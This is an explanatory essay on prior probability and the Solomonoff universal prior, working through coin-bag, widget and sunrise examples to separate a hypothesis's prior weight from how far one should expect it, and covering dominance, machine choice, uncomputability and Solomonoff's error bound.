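# Prior probability and anticipated measure: why a universal prior gives weight to scenarios one never expects to encounter

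## What a prior allows and what a reasoner expects

A prior probability is the probability a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before taking some evidence into account. Doctors use one when they ask how common a disease is before they read a patient's test result. Most priors rest on earlier experience, but philosophers and computer scientists have asked what prior a reasoner could start from with no experience. One answer is a universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. A reasoner who adopts it gives some probability to the sun ceasing to rise on a particular date, and to many stranger events, without necessarily expecting any of them.

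A universal prior can give weight to a scenario one never expects to encounter because a scenario's weight in the prior is different from the degree to which one should expect to encounter it. *Prior weight* is the probability of a hypothesis or a possible world before any observation. *Anticipated measure* is the share of the total weight that falls on a particular next experience, given what one has observed and that one is there to observe. Anticipated measure has to be calculated from prior weight, and much of that weight can drop out in the calculation.

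### Worlds and hypotheses

A possible world is one complete way things might go. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* treats probabilities as weights on whole histories of the world. People disagree about whether these weights measure belief, degrees of reality or degrees of concern, but the arithmetic is the same on each view. A hypothesis is a claim that is true in some possible worlds and false in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies such a claim with the set of possibilities in which it is true, so the claim's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those possibilities.

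A bag holds 100 coins, of which 90 are fair, 9 have heads on both sides and 1 has tails on both sides. Someone draws a coin without examining it and plans to toss it eleven times. The prior for the coin in hand is 0.90 fair, 0.09 two-headed and 0.01 two-tailed. Suppose a world consists of a kind of coin and a full record of the eleven tosses. Eleven tosses can come out in 2,048 ways, so the fair coin accounts for 2,048 worlds, each with a weight of 0.90/2,048, or about 0.00044. The two-headed coin has a single world with the whole 0.09 on it, and the two-tailed coin has one with 0.01. The 2,050 weights add up to 1.

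### Ten heads

Now suppose the first ten tosses all land heads. The standard updating rule, conditionalization, sets the weight of every world that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining weights by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Only three of the 2,050 worlds keep any weight. In one, the coin is two-headed. In the other two, it is fair and lands heads ten times by luck, and the eleventh toss is heads in one and tails in the other. Together these three worlds held about 9% of the original weight, so the common factor is about eleven. The two-headed world ends up with 99.03% of the weight and each fair world with 0.48%.

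The multiplication does not change the ratios among the surviving worlds. The two-headed world had about 205 times the weight of either surviving fair-coin world before the first toss, and it still does. But the tosses have eliminated 2,046 of the fair coin's 2,048 worlds.

Bayes's rule gets the same result without a list of worlds. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

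The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after updating. P(H) is the prior. P(D | H), the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, is called the *likelihood*. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. A fair coin lands heads ten times running with probability 1/1,024, so its likelihood times its prior is about 0.0009. The product is 1 × 0.09 for the two-headed coin and 0 × 0.01 for the two-tailed coin. The three products sum to about 0.0909, which is P(D). Dividing each product by P(D) gives posteriors of just under 1% for the fair coin, just over 99% for the two-headed coin, and zero for the two-tailed coin.

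One can also apply the rule toss by toss, using each posterior as the prior for the next toss. The first head rules out the two-tailed coin and leaves the fair coin with a probability of 83%. After the fourth head, the two-headed coin becomes more probable than the fair one.

These figures are probabilities of hypotheses. The probability of an outcome, called its *predictive probability*, is the average of the probabilities the hypotheses give it, weighted by each hypothesis's current probability. Before any toss, the predictive probability of tails is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, or 46%. After ten heads it is 0.0097 × 0.5, or about 0.5%. Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, notes for a statistics course at MIT, use priors and posteriors for hypotheses and predictive probabilities for data. With the coins, predictive probability and anticipated measure coincide, because the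 person tossing will see the eleventh result whichever coin it is. The two can differ when hypotheses disagree about whether there will be a next observation or how many observers will make it.

### Four meanings of "how likely is it?"

Someone who asks how likely a scenario is may want to know how much weight the hypothesis had at the start, how much it has now, how probable an event would be if the hypothesis were true, or how far to expect the event. After ten heads, with tails on the eleventh toss as the event, the answers are these:

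| Coin | Weight at the start | Weight now | Chance of tails next, if this is the coin | Amount it adds to the expectation of tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | 0.97% | 50% | 0.48% |
| Two-headed | 9% | 99.03% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-tailed | 1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All coins | 100% | 100% | – | 0.48% |

Ten heads rule out the two-tailed coin. Its prior was still 1%, and it would still be certain to land tails, but neither fact is now a reason to expect tails. Any remaining expectation of tails comes from the fair coin, which is now unlikely.

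The easiest of these quantities to confuse are the probability of a hypothesis given the data and the probability of the data given the hypothesis. The word "likelihood" adds to the confusion because it means probability in ordinary speech, and Orloff and Bloom (2014) teach the term reluctantly for that reason in *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with mortality figures. Of the Americans alive at the start of 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, including about 1.36 million of the 16.6 million aged 75 or over. The проbability that someone who died was a senior was therefore 57%, but the probability that a senior died was only about 8%.

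A hypothesis can predict the data best and still be the least probable. In Orloff and Bloom's example, a drawer holds two fair coins, two that land heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. A coin drawn at random lands heads once. The 90% coin predicts that result best, but its posterior probability is 29%, against 32% for the fair type and 39% for the 60% type. The drawer held only one 90% coin, and a single head is not enough evidence to make up for that.

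"We cannot rule it out" means only that a hypothesis has a present weight above zero, which is as true of a hypothesis at 40% as of one at a trillionth. Whether to expect it depends on how large that weight is. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, describes anticipating an event as betting some of one's time on thinking through its consequences, and being surprised as landing in a situation one made no plans for. By that standard, a person who has seen ten heads should briefly consider the possibility of tails, but not the possibility that the coin is two-tailed.

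### Bits of evidence

Very small probabilities are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying odds becomes adding bits. An observation twice as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival doubles the odds in favour of the first, which counts as one bit of evidence. The two-headed coin starts at odds of 1 to 10 against the fair coin, or −3.3 bits. Each head is twice as probable from a two-headed coin as from a fair one, so it adds one bit. Ten heads bring the total to +6.7 bits, or odds of about 102 to 1.

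Twenty bits of evidence multiply the odds of a hypothesis by 2^20, or about a million. Whether that makes the hypothesis believable depends on its prior probability. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. Each beep provides two bits of evidence, so a ticket that sets off ten independent boxes has twenty bits in its favour. It is still almost certainly a loser, because about 125 losing tickets would also set off all ten boxes. It takes fourteen boxes, or 28 bits, to bring the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the ticket being the winner.

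People constantly encounter evidence this strong. Mark Xu uses his own name as an example. The odds that a stranger has that name are, generously, one to a million. Once he has introduced himself, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence carries the same name. His introduction shifts the odds by roughly 24 bits, so a tiny prior is no great obstacle when the evidence is good.

No finite amount of evidence can shift a prior of exactly zero, which corresponds to minus infinity on the scale of bits, as the online reference site Arbital points out in *Bayes' rule*. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a prior of zero gives a posterior of zero whatever the likelihood.

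### Why include what nobody expects?

A prior meant to cover everything must therefore include scenarios that nobody expects. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (Jaynes, 1995) shows what goes wrong without them. An imaginary robot inspects a box of widgets that it knows came from one of eleven machines. Ten of the machines make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. The robot tests fifty widgets, and every one is defective. Because it considers only these two hypotheses, it becomes almost certain that the box came from the eleventh machine, which no person would believe after fifty failures in a row.

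Jaynes's remedy is to add a third hypothesis, that something has gone badly wrong and 99% of the widgets are defective, with a prior of one in a million. It makes no practical difference in ordinary use, but if every widget tested is bad, it becomes a serious contender after ten and more probable than not after eleven. Including it reduces the weight of the other two hypotheses by only a millionth, and without it the robot could never reach the right answer in such a case, however many widgets it tested.

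The widget hypothesis stays unexpected until the evidence favours it. Other hypotheses are harder to dismiss because they already fit the evidence perfectly. Matolcsi's example is the hypothesis that the sun will rise every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. On 31 May 2026, every recorded sunrise fit this hypothesis as well as it fit ordinary astronomy, but people were still right to expect the sun to keep rising.

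The bag of coins can also hold a scenario of this sort. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the coin in hand is a mechanical device that lands heads ten times and tails ever after. Ten heads raise the device's weight about elevenfold, to one in 91,000, because it was certain to produce them and most of the competing weight has gone. But the two-headed coin was also certain to produce them, and it started with 90,000 times the device's weight. The evidence cannot change that ratio, so including the device barely raises the chance of tails on the next toss, from 0.484% to 0.485%. The two-tailed coin adds nothing to the expectation of tails because the evidence has eliminated it, whereas the device adds very little because it started so far behind the two-headed coin, which fits the evidence equally well.

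If the next ten tosses all land tails, the small prior weight on the device starts to matter. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin. A fair coin produces that exact sequence of twenty results with probability one in 1,048,576, so the evidence favours the device over the fair coin by twenty bits, just enough to make up for its prior of one in a million. The device is now slightly more probable than the fair coin, at 54%. A reasoner who had given it no weight would still believe the coin was fair and attribute the sequence to luck.

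None of this settles how small the device's starting weight should have been. If it had started at 9%, the same as the two-headed coin, the two would still have been equally likely after ten heads, and the right expectation of tails would have been about one half. Bayes's rule can be applied to either prior. Philosophers call the question of which to choose the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior whose probabilities are coherent, while objective Bayesians hold that there are further rules. Matolcsi, for one, is unwilling to treat a friend's 50% credence that Bigfoot is in the next room as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream. A universal prior is one attempt to explain what is wrong with that credence even before anyone has checked the room.

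## How the Solomonoff prior divides weight among possible worlds

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a universal prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. The prior represents everything a reasoner observes as a single string of zeros and ones. A record of sunrises, for example, could have a 1 for each day the sun rose and a 0 for each day it did not. A scenario is a computer program that writes such a string.

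### Random input to a universal machine

The programs run on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses a monotone machine, which reads its input and writes its output from left to right and never erases anything. A few bits of input can make it write for ever. A *universal* monotone machine can imitate every other monotone machine. Its input starts with a code for the machine to imitate, and the remaining bits are that machine's own input. No code is the beginning of another, so it is always clear where the code ends.

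Now let a fair coin supply the input, one bit at a time. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, and a program p with a length of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^−|p|. Adding up the programs gives the definition:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

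A program is minimal if the machine needs all of the program's bits to write x. If 01 is enough to produce x, then 010 and 011 also produce it, but their probabilities of 1/8 each are already part of the 1/4 for 01. Counting only minimal programs avoids adding these probabilities twice.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program for x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can write it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program for it is much shorter than one that lists the results. The shortest program contributes 2^−K(x) to M(x), and longer programs for the same string add to it.

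### A machine with four programs

A universal machine has infinitely many codes, but a machine with four is enough to show the arithmetic. The table lists each code's share of all random inputs and how much it adds to the prior of each of two strings.

| Code | What the machine writes | Share of inputs | Adds to M(000) | Adds to M(0001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zeros for ever | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
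| 10 | 0101… for ever | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | Three zeros, then ones for ever | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 111 | A copy of the rest of the input | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| All | – | 1 | 41/64 | 17/128 |

The copying program writes 000 only if the next three bits of input are 000, so it needs six bits in all and adds 1/64 to the prior of 000. The program that writes zeros and the copying program together give 0000 a prior of 65/128. A reasoner who uses this prior and has seen three zeros therefore gives a fourth zero a probability of 65/82, or 79%.

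Most long strings have no program except the copying one. This is true of 1,021 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings. Each of them has a prior of 1/8,192, and together they have about 12.5% of the weight. At 100 bits, each such string has a prior of about 10^−31, but together they still have almost exactly one eighth of the weight. Someone who uses the prior therefore assigns a probability of one in eight to seeing some complicated string, but a negligible probability to any particular one.

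### Programs and probability distributions

The copying program amounts to the hypothesis that a fair coin produces the data. Its input is random, so its output is random too. More generally, one can group the inputs by their opening codes and treat each code as a probability distribution over strings. The prior then becomes a weighted average, or mixture:

M(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

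Here μ₁(x) is the probability that the first distribution gives to a string beginning with x, and w₁ is the probability that the random input starts with a code for that distribution. For the four-program machine and the string 000, the sum is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ⅛ × 1 + ⅛ × ⅛, which is 41/64 as before. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves that the two forms are exactly equal for every universal machine.

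The mixture contains every probability distribution that a computer can calculate. It also contains some that a computer can only approximate from below, because no algorithm can list all the computable distributions without including others. Some of these correspond to programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities M gives to the possible next bits can add up to less than one.

People sometimes describe the prior as covering deterministic programs and sometimes as covering distributions. The choice seems to matter for data that look random, such as the timing of radioactive decays. If hypotheses can be distributions, "each bit is a fair coin toss" is a short hypothesis however long the record becomes, so nothing favours the conclusion that a short algorithm must have produced data that only look random. That conclusion becomes tempting if every hypothesis has to be a program that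 writes one string, because a long random record then needs a long program.

On a monotone machine, the two versions give the same numbers. In the deterministic version, a program for a record of 1,000 random bits consists of the code 111 followed by the record. It is 1,003 bits long, so its weight is 2^−1,003. In the other version, the fair-coin hypothesis has a weight of 2^−3 and gives the record a probability of 2^−1,000, and their product is also 2^−1,003. The versions differ only if every program must stop reading after a finite code and write an endless string without further input. Such programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a fair coin has zero probability of producing any of their endless strings. A prior built only from these programs would leave out the hypothesis that the data are truly random.

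A secret algorithm would also have to reproduce every bit. There are fewer than 2^901 programs of 900 bits or fewer, and each writes at most one record of 1,000 bits, so the probability that any of them matches 1,000 fair coin tosses is below 2^−99.

### Why no computable scenario gets zero

Every term in the mixture is zero or more, so the total is at least as large as any single term. This gives the inequality

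M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest code for the distribution μ. Mathematicians say that M *dominates* μ. (Textbooks often measure K(μ) on a separate machine, and the inequality then holds up to a constant factor.) Every computable distribution has a code of some finite length, so M gives some weight to every string that any computable distribution allows. Jaynes's robot could not suspect that 99% of the widgets were defective until someone added that hypothesis. A reasoner who starts from M already has it.

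The inequality also gives an estimate of a scenario's weight. A program for "the sun rises every day until day N and never again" needs the instructions for daily sunrises and a way to specify N. There are about 3.65 million days in the next 10,000 years, so specifying an arbitrary one takes about 22 bits. The scenario therefore has roughly one four-millionth of the weight of endless sunrises, and somewhat less after counting the instructions for stopping.

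### Size and strangeness

Those 22 bits measure how hard the day is to describe, and a distant day can be easier to describe than a near one. On most ordinary machines, describing a stop after exactly one billion days takes fewer bits than describing a stop after 2,738,164 days.

The physical size of a world also has little effect on its weight. A short program can specify a few laws and a simple starting state, then run until galaxies form. Running it for longer, or over a larger space, adds almost nothing to its length. A page of 3,000 random letters takes about 14,000 bits to specify. A universe with 10^22 stars can therefore have more weight than one containing only that page, as long as its laws and starting state take fewer bits. The number of people in a scenario can likewise grow much faster than its weight shrinks, which causes problems for decisions with very large stakes.

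The Solomonoff prior adds no penalty for strangeness beyond the length of a scenario's description. A program for a world where gravity reverses on every prime-numbered day needs only a few more instructions than one for a world with ordinary gravity. By contrast, an exact account of one uneventful Tuesday, including the position of every leaf, takes an enormous number of bits.

### The choice of machine

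All these weights depend on which universal machine runs the programs. Matolcsi's friend, who gives a 50% credence to Bigfoot being in the next room, can exploit this by building a new machine from an ordinary universal one. If the input starts with 0, the new machine writes out everything the friend has seen so far, followed by the discovery of Bigfoot next door. If the input starts with 1, it passes the remaining input to the ordinary machine. The new machine is still universal, because it can do anything the ordinary machine can with one extra bit of input. But its prior gives at least half of the weight to Bigfoot, and the friend's past experience raises that weight because the built-in program predicts all of it correctly.

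The standard reply begins with the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The constant depends on how many bits each machine needs to imitate the other. Likewise, the two versions of M differ by at most a fixed factor. The constant can be very large. The friend's machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs the whole Bigfoot program to imitate the friend's, and that could take millions of bits. Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. The difference in complexity per bit shrinks towards zero if two people fix their machines and then look at longer and longer strings, but the difference can be as large as they like if they choose their machines after fixing a string.

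Defenders add that different machines' predictions almost always converge as observations accumulate. This helps once the friend has looked in the next room, but it gives no reason to doubt Bigfoot beforehand. Another reply is that the friend's machine is artificial and a reasonable machine would be simple. But if "simple" means having a short program, one first has to choose a machine on which to measure the program's length. Sterkenburg suspects that any argument for a preferred machine is an argument for particular assumptions about the world. That seems right. The universal prior does not refute the friend, but it moves the dispute from Bigfoot to the design of the machine, where a built-in assumption favoring Bigfoot is easier to spot.

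The weights of individual hypotheses are even less stable than the weights of strings. Suppose a machine requires each code to be written twice in a row. A 20-bit code becomes a 40-bit code, and its weight falls from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. The weight of a 200-bit code falls by a factor of 2^200. No fixed factor bounds all such changes, even though one does bound the change in M.

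Different weights can also produce the same M. In an example of Lang's, adapted here to coins, the hypotheses are "all heads", "all tails" and "one fair toss decides between all heads and all tails". Giving each a third of the weight gives every string the same probability as giving half to "all heads", half to "all tails" and nothing to the single toss. So M can fix the weight of a set of observations without fixing how to divide that weight among the mechanisms that might produce them.

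### Does simplicity do the work?

Many writers present the prior as a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, casts doubt on this by replacing the fair coin that supplies the input with another computable source of random bits. Any such source will do if it gives no single endless string a positive probability, for example a coin that comes up 1 nine times out of ten. That coin produces a code of ten 1s about 35% of the time, but an equally long code of ten 0s only once in ten billion tries.

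Sterkenburg proves that every such source leads to the same collection of priors, as long as one considers all the universal machines whose codes the source can produce. Any prior produced by the biased coin with one machine can also be produced by the fair coin with another. The rule that each extra bit halves the weight therefore depends on describing these priors in terms of a fair coin. In Sterkenburg's view, the priors predict well because they dominate every computable distribution, and it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds.

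A weaker preference for short programs follows from arithmetic alone. At most a million programs can have a weight of one millionth or more, because the weights cannot add up to more than one. Every program longer than the longest of these must therefore have a weight under one millionth. This is true whatever the source of randomness, but it does not determine the length at which the decline begins, so a prior could still favour thousand-bit programs over ten-bit ones.

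### A prior that no computer can calculate

No computer can calculate M exactly. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−|p| whenever a minimal program p writes x. But some programs run for a very long time before they write anything, and no general method can identify the ones that will eventually write x. The total is therefore always a lower bound, and its distance from M(x) is unknown. Predictions are harder still to approximate, because each is a ratio of two values of M, and an estimate of that ratio can go down as well as up.

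A computable approximation, such as one that cuts off every program after a certain number of steps, would remedy this but give up the main attraction of the prior, because every computable prior rules out some computable scenario. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963. Given any computable method of prediction, one can build a string by calculating the method's probabilities for the next bit at each step and writing down the less probable one. The string is computable because the method is, but the method never gives more than 50% to the bit that comes next. It therefore gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^−n, and the endless string a probability of zero.

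Neth used this result in 2023 to pose a dilemma, which Sterkenburg summarises. Defenders of the universal prior answer the objection about machines by appealing to long-run convergence, and the objection about computability by appealing to approximations. Neth argues that they cannot do both. Different versions of M converge because none gives zero probability to anything another allows. But two computable approximations can rule out different strings, in which case they are not guaranteed to ever agree.

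A defender could say that M is the reasoner's true prior and that the approximation only estimates it, as 3.14 estimates π. But it is hard to say in what sense a physical reasoner has the prior M if all its predictions come from a computable procedure. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to M, given a suitable machine and cut-off. The advice to approximate M therefore gives very little guidance. The dilemma is a much smaller problem for M as an ideal, since the ideal never depended on anyone being able to calculate it.

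### Worlds that no program can describe

M dominates every computable distribution, but the universe may not be computable. Dai (2009), in the mailing-list discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, argued that there is no reason to assume the universe is computable. A computable universe could not contain a halting oracle, a device that correctly reports, for any program, whether it will eventually stop, because Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The mixture therefore includes no hypothesis that a certain box will answer every such question correctly forever.

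M still gives weight to any finite list of the oracle's answers, and the weight can be surprisingly large. A computer can work out which of the first million programs stop if it is given the number that do. It runs them all in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest must run for ever. The number takes at most 20 bits, so a program made up of those bits and a fixed set of instructions can write all million answers. The number of bits needed rises slowly as the list gets longer, but no finite program can write the whole endless list.

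Dai also argued that no prior can be completely universal. For any prior P and an extremely small number with a short name, there is a first string, in alphabetical order, to which P gives less weight than that number. This string has a short description, so a completely universal prior should give it a reasonable amount of weight, but P gives it almost none. Solomonoff's prior avoids the contradiction because the description is not a program, and no program can find the string. The same argument applies to any extension of the prior that covers such descriptions.

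Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that the prior does not need to assume a computable universe. It only has to do about as well as any computable method of prediction, and that includes the methods of people who believe in halting oracles. Suppose a predictor loses one bit when it gives a probability of 1/2 to what happens, and ten bits when it gives 1/1,024. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

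−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

On any string, computable or not, M loses at most K(μ) bits more than μ in total, however long the string becomes.

Dai then imagined an adversary with a computer powerful enough to calculate M. The adversary always chooses the bit that M makes less probable, so a reasoner who guesses the more probable bit is wrong every time. The simple rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often, so its lead over the reasoner grows without limit. Yudkowsky objected to counting right and wrong guesses, because M's probabilities would approach 50% and its errors would become tiny. The inequality supports his objection. If the fair-coin hypothesis has a three-bit code, M can lose at most three bits more than a coin would. M loses 0.32 bits more than a coin each time it gives 60% to the wrong bit, so it can do this at most nine times against this adversary.

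Dai's later example works without an adversary by using the busy beaver numbers BB(1), BB(2), BB(3) and so on, which grow faster than any computable sequence. The data consist of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, with the argument doubling each time. In every round, a bet on 1 pays 2^−100 whatever happens, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0. A person who knows the rule can prove that, after the first few blocks, the best computable strategy is to bet on 1 every time. A reasoner who uses M keeps betting on 0 at places that are easy to describe, such as twice the length of the previous block, because M gives a zero there a probability above 2^−100. The lost payments add up without limit. Yudkowsky's bound still holds, because it limits the errors in M's probabilities, not the losses from bets. But the person profits from a belief about the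 data that no program could turn into exact probabilities.

Abram Demski, another participant, noted that some larger uncomputable priors dominate M. Competing with every computable predictor is therefore not a reason to prefer M to all other priors. Moving to a larger prior does not end the problem. Sterkenburg explains that versions of the diagonal argument also apply to machines with a halting oracle and at every further level, so each level has scenarios that its predictors cannot learn.

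## How evidence turns prior weight into expectation

The Solomonoff prior M gives a probability to every string of observations, so it already contains a prediction for whatever comes next. If x is the record so far, the predictive probability that the next bit is a 1 is

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is the record with a 1 added at the end. Random inputs that make the machine write anything other than x count towards neither number, so they no longer affect the prediction.

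The machine with four programs shows how this works. Each column of the table gives the weights of the programs after a different record.

| Program | Before any data | After 000 | After 0000 | After 0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros for ever | 50% | 78.0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| 0101… for ever | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three zeros, then ones for ever | 12.5% | 19.5% | 0% | 94.1% |
| A copy of the random input | 12.5% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
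| Chance that the next bit is 0 | 93.8% | 79.3% | 99.2% | 2.9% |

The second zero eliminates the alternating program. The two programs that predicted three zeros with certainty stay at a weight ratio of four to one until the fourth bit, which eliminates one of them. No record can eliminate the copying program, but each bit halves its weight relative to any program that predicted that bit with certainty.

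The same calculation works for hypotheses that are probability distributions, and *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* shows that it gives the posterior-weighted average of their predictions. The reasoner never has to choose a single hypothesis. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, stresses that the aim in this setting is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the process that generates it.

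### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions are good whenever some computable probability distribution μ generates the data. Someone who knew μ would give the next bit a probability of μ(1 | x) of being a 1. The reasoner's error is the difference between M(1 | x) and this ideal figure. Square the error at each step, take its average over the records that μ could produce, and add up the averages for all steps, however many there are. The total has a limit:

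Σ E[(M(1 | x) − μ(1 | x))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

By dominance, the natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K(μ) × ln 2 for any record x. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit of the record. By a standard inequality, the expected value of each term is at least twice the squared error at that step. The total squared error is therefore at most half of K(μ) × ln 2, which is the bound.

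If μ has a 100-bit code, the total is at most 34.7. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most 3,466, even over an endless record. The expected number of errors of 0.5 or more is at most 139.

A deterministic μ always produces the same string, so no averaging is needed. M gives the empty record a probability of 1, and by dominance the probability of the true record always stays at or above 2^−K(μ). Each time the reasoner gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the record falls by at least half. With a 100-bit program, this can happen at most 100 times. Hutter adds that no method could do much better for most μ. The data must supply about K(μ) bits of information, and Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that a binary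 record supplies at most one bit per step.

In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) calls this kind of guarantee universal reliability, meaning that whatever mechanism generates the data, the method does not do much worse than someone who knows the mechanism. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses Solomonoff's sum as the primary measure of how well learned approximations to M predict.

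### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the total error but not how late an error can occur. Suppose a program writes a billion zeros and then ones forever. Its code is short, because a billion is easy to describe, so the bound on the total is small. But by the time the first 1 arrives, the reasoner will be almost certain of another zero and will make a large error at that step. The same could happen after a trillion zeros. Hutter says that after a fixed number of observations the total bounds give no guarantee about the next one, and Chernov and colleagues attribute this to universality. A narrower set of hypotheses, such as those in which every observation is an independent draw from the same urn, allows useful statements about the error at a particular step.

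The bound can also be far too pessimistic after some data have been observed. Chernov and colleagues imagine a sequence that repeats one typical colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Describing the image takes about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows for millions of errors, even though anyone who has seen the image a few times will expect it again. They prove a bound on future errors that depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe μ *given the data so far*, a number that is small after one image.

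The bound also doesn't guarantee that the reasoner's guesses will come true. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even a person who knows this and always guesses heads will be wrong on about 300,000 of a million tosses. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the extra mistakes made by a user of M grow only with the square root of the informed person's mistakes. If the coin has a 100-bit code, one of Hutter's inequalities limits the extra mistakes here to about 13,000.

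The bound is also an average over the records that μ could produce. The predictions converge to those of μ with probability 1, but Chernov and colleagues note that M's probabilities can keep oscillating along some sequences that pass every algorithmic test of randomness. These exceptions have a combined probability of zero. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes a different predictor that avoids them. It uses the one computable distribution that best explains the data so far, and its total squared error stays finite along every random sequence.

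The bound applies only to predictions. If two hypotheses give the same probabilities to every possible observation, the reasoner can predict perfectly and never find out which is true.

A reasoner can predict well even if the prior gives weight to odd scenarios. A scenario can start with some weight and still not be expected if the evidence refutes it, a simpler rival fits the same evidence, it makes no difference to anything the reasoner observes, or it is a rare outcome of a probable hypothesis.

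### Scenarios the evidence refutes

*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) applies M to the claim that all ravens are black. Each observed object is either a raven or not, and either black or not. The prior weight of the claim is the combined weight of all programs that never print a non-black raven. This could be a large share of the total, but a single non-black raven eliminates all these programs, so the claim's posterior becomes zero.

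Someone could still insist that all ravens are black and that a prankster painted this one white. That is a different hypothesis. It is consistent with the observation, but it started with less weight because its program has to describe the prankster as well as the ravens.

Evidence can also make a hypothesis negligible without contradicting it. For example, under the hypothesis that the sun has an independent 1% chance of failing to rise each day, the probability of 1,000 sunrises in a row is about 1 in 23,000. For 10,000 sunrises, which take about 27 years, the probability is about 2 in 10^44. The hypothesis's posterior never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to matter.

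### The sunrise and the named date

A person whose watch shows one o'clock usually concludes that it is one o'clock. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) lists other explanations that fit equally well. It could be three o'clock and the watch two hours slow, or ten in the morning because a friend moved the hands forward as a joke. Looking at the watch again cannot separate these explanations, since they all predict the same reading. The person believes the watch because the alternatives require extra assumptions.

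Suppose the program for "the sun rises every day until a named date and never again" needs 20 more bits than the program for "the sun rises every day", to encode the instruction to stop and the date. Under M, its prior weight is then 2^−20 times that of the shorter program, or about one millionth. If endless sunrises start with a weight of 1 in 1,024, the weights change as follows.

| Situation | Endless sunrises | Sunrises until the named date |
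|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.07 billion |
| After a long run of sunrises, with the date still ahead | Nearly 1 | About 1 in a million |
| The sun rises on the morning after the date | Nearly 1 | 0 |
| The sun does not rise that morning | 0 | Depends on the remaining rivals |

The early sunrises raise the weight of the dated hypothesis about a thousandfold, but they raise the weight of the endless-sunrise hypothesis by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays at one to a million, even after five thousand years. On the evening of the named date, the reasoner should still give odds of about a million to one that the sun will rise in the morning.

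This is the chance for only one of many possible dates. Suppose that 8 of the 20 bits encode the instruction to stop and 12 encode the date. Twelve bits can specify any of 4,096 days, or about eleven years. Together, the 4,096 dated hypotheses have 1/256 of the weight of endless sunrises. So the reasoner assigns a chance of about one in a million to the sun stopping on any particular day, but about 0.4% to its stopping at some point in the eleven years. Each sunrise rules out one date. Someone who knows some astronomy could estimate the chance on better grounds, but the arithmetic shows that not expecting the sun to stop on any particular day is a much weaker claim than not expecting it to stop at all.

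Laplace's older calculation shows why the hypothesis that the sun will always rise needs some prior weight. He treated each sunrise as a toss of a coin with an unknown bias and gave equal prior weight to every bias between 0 and 1. After n sunrises without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is then 1/(n + 2). Laplace thought the sun had risen 1,826,213 times, which makes the chance 1 in 1,826,215. He warned that this figure applied only to someone who knew nothing about why the sun rises.

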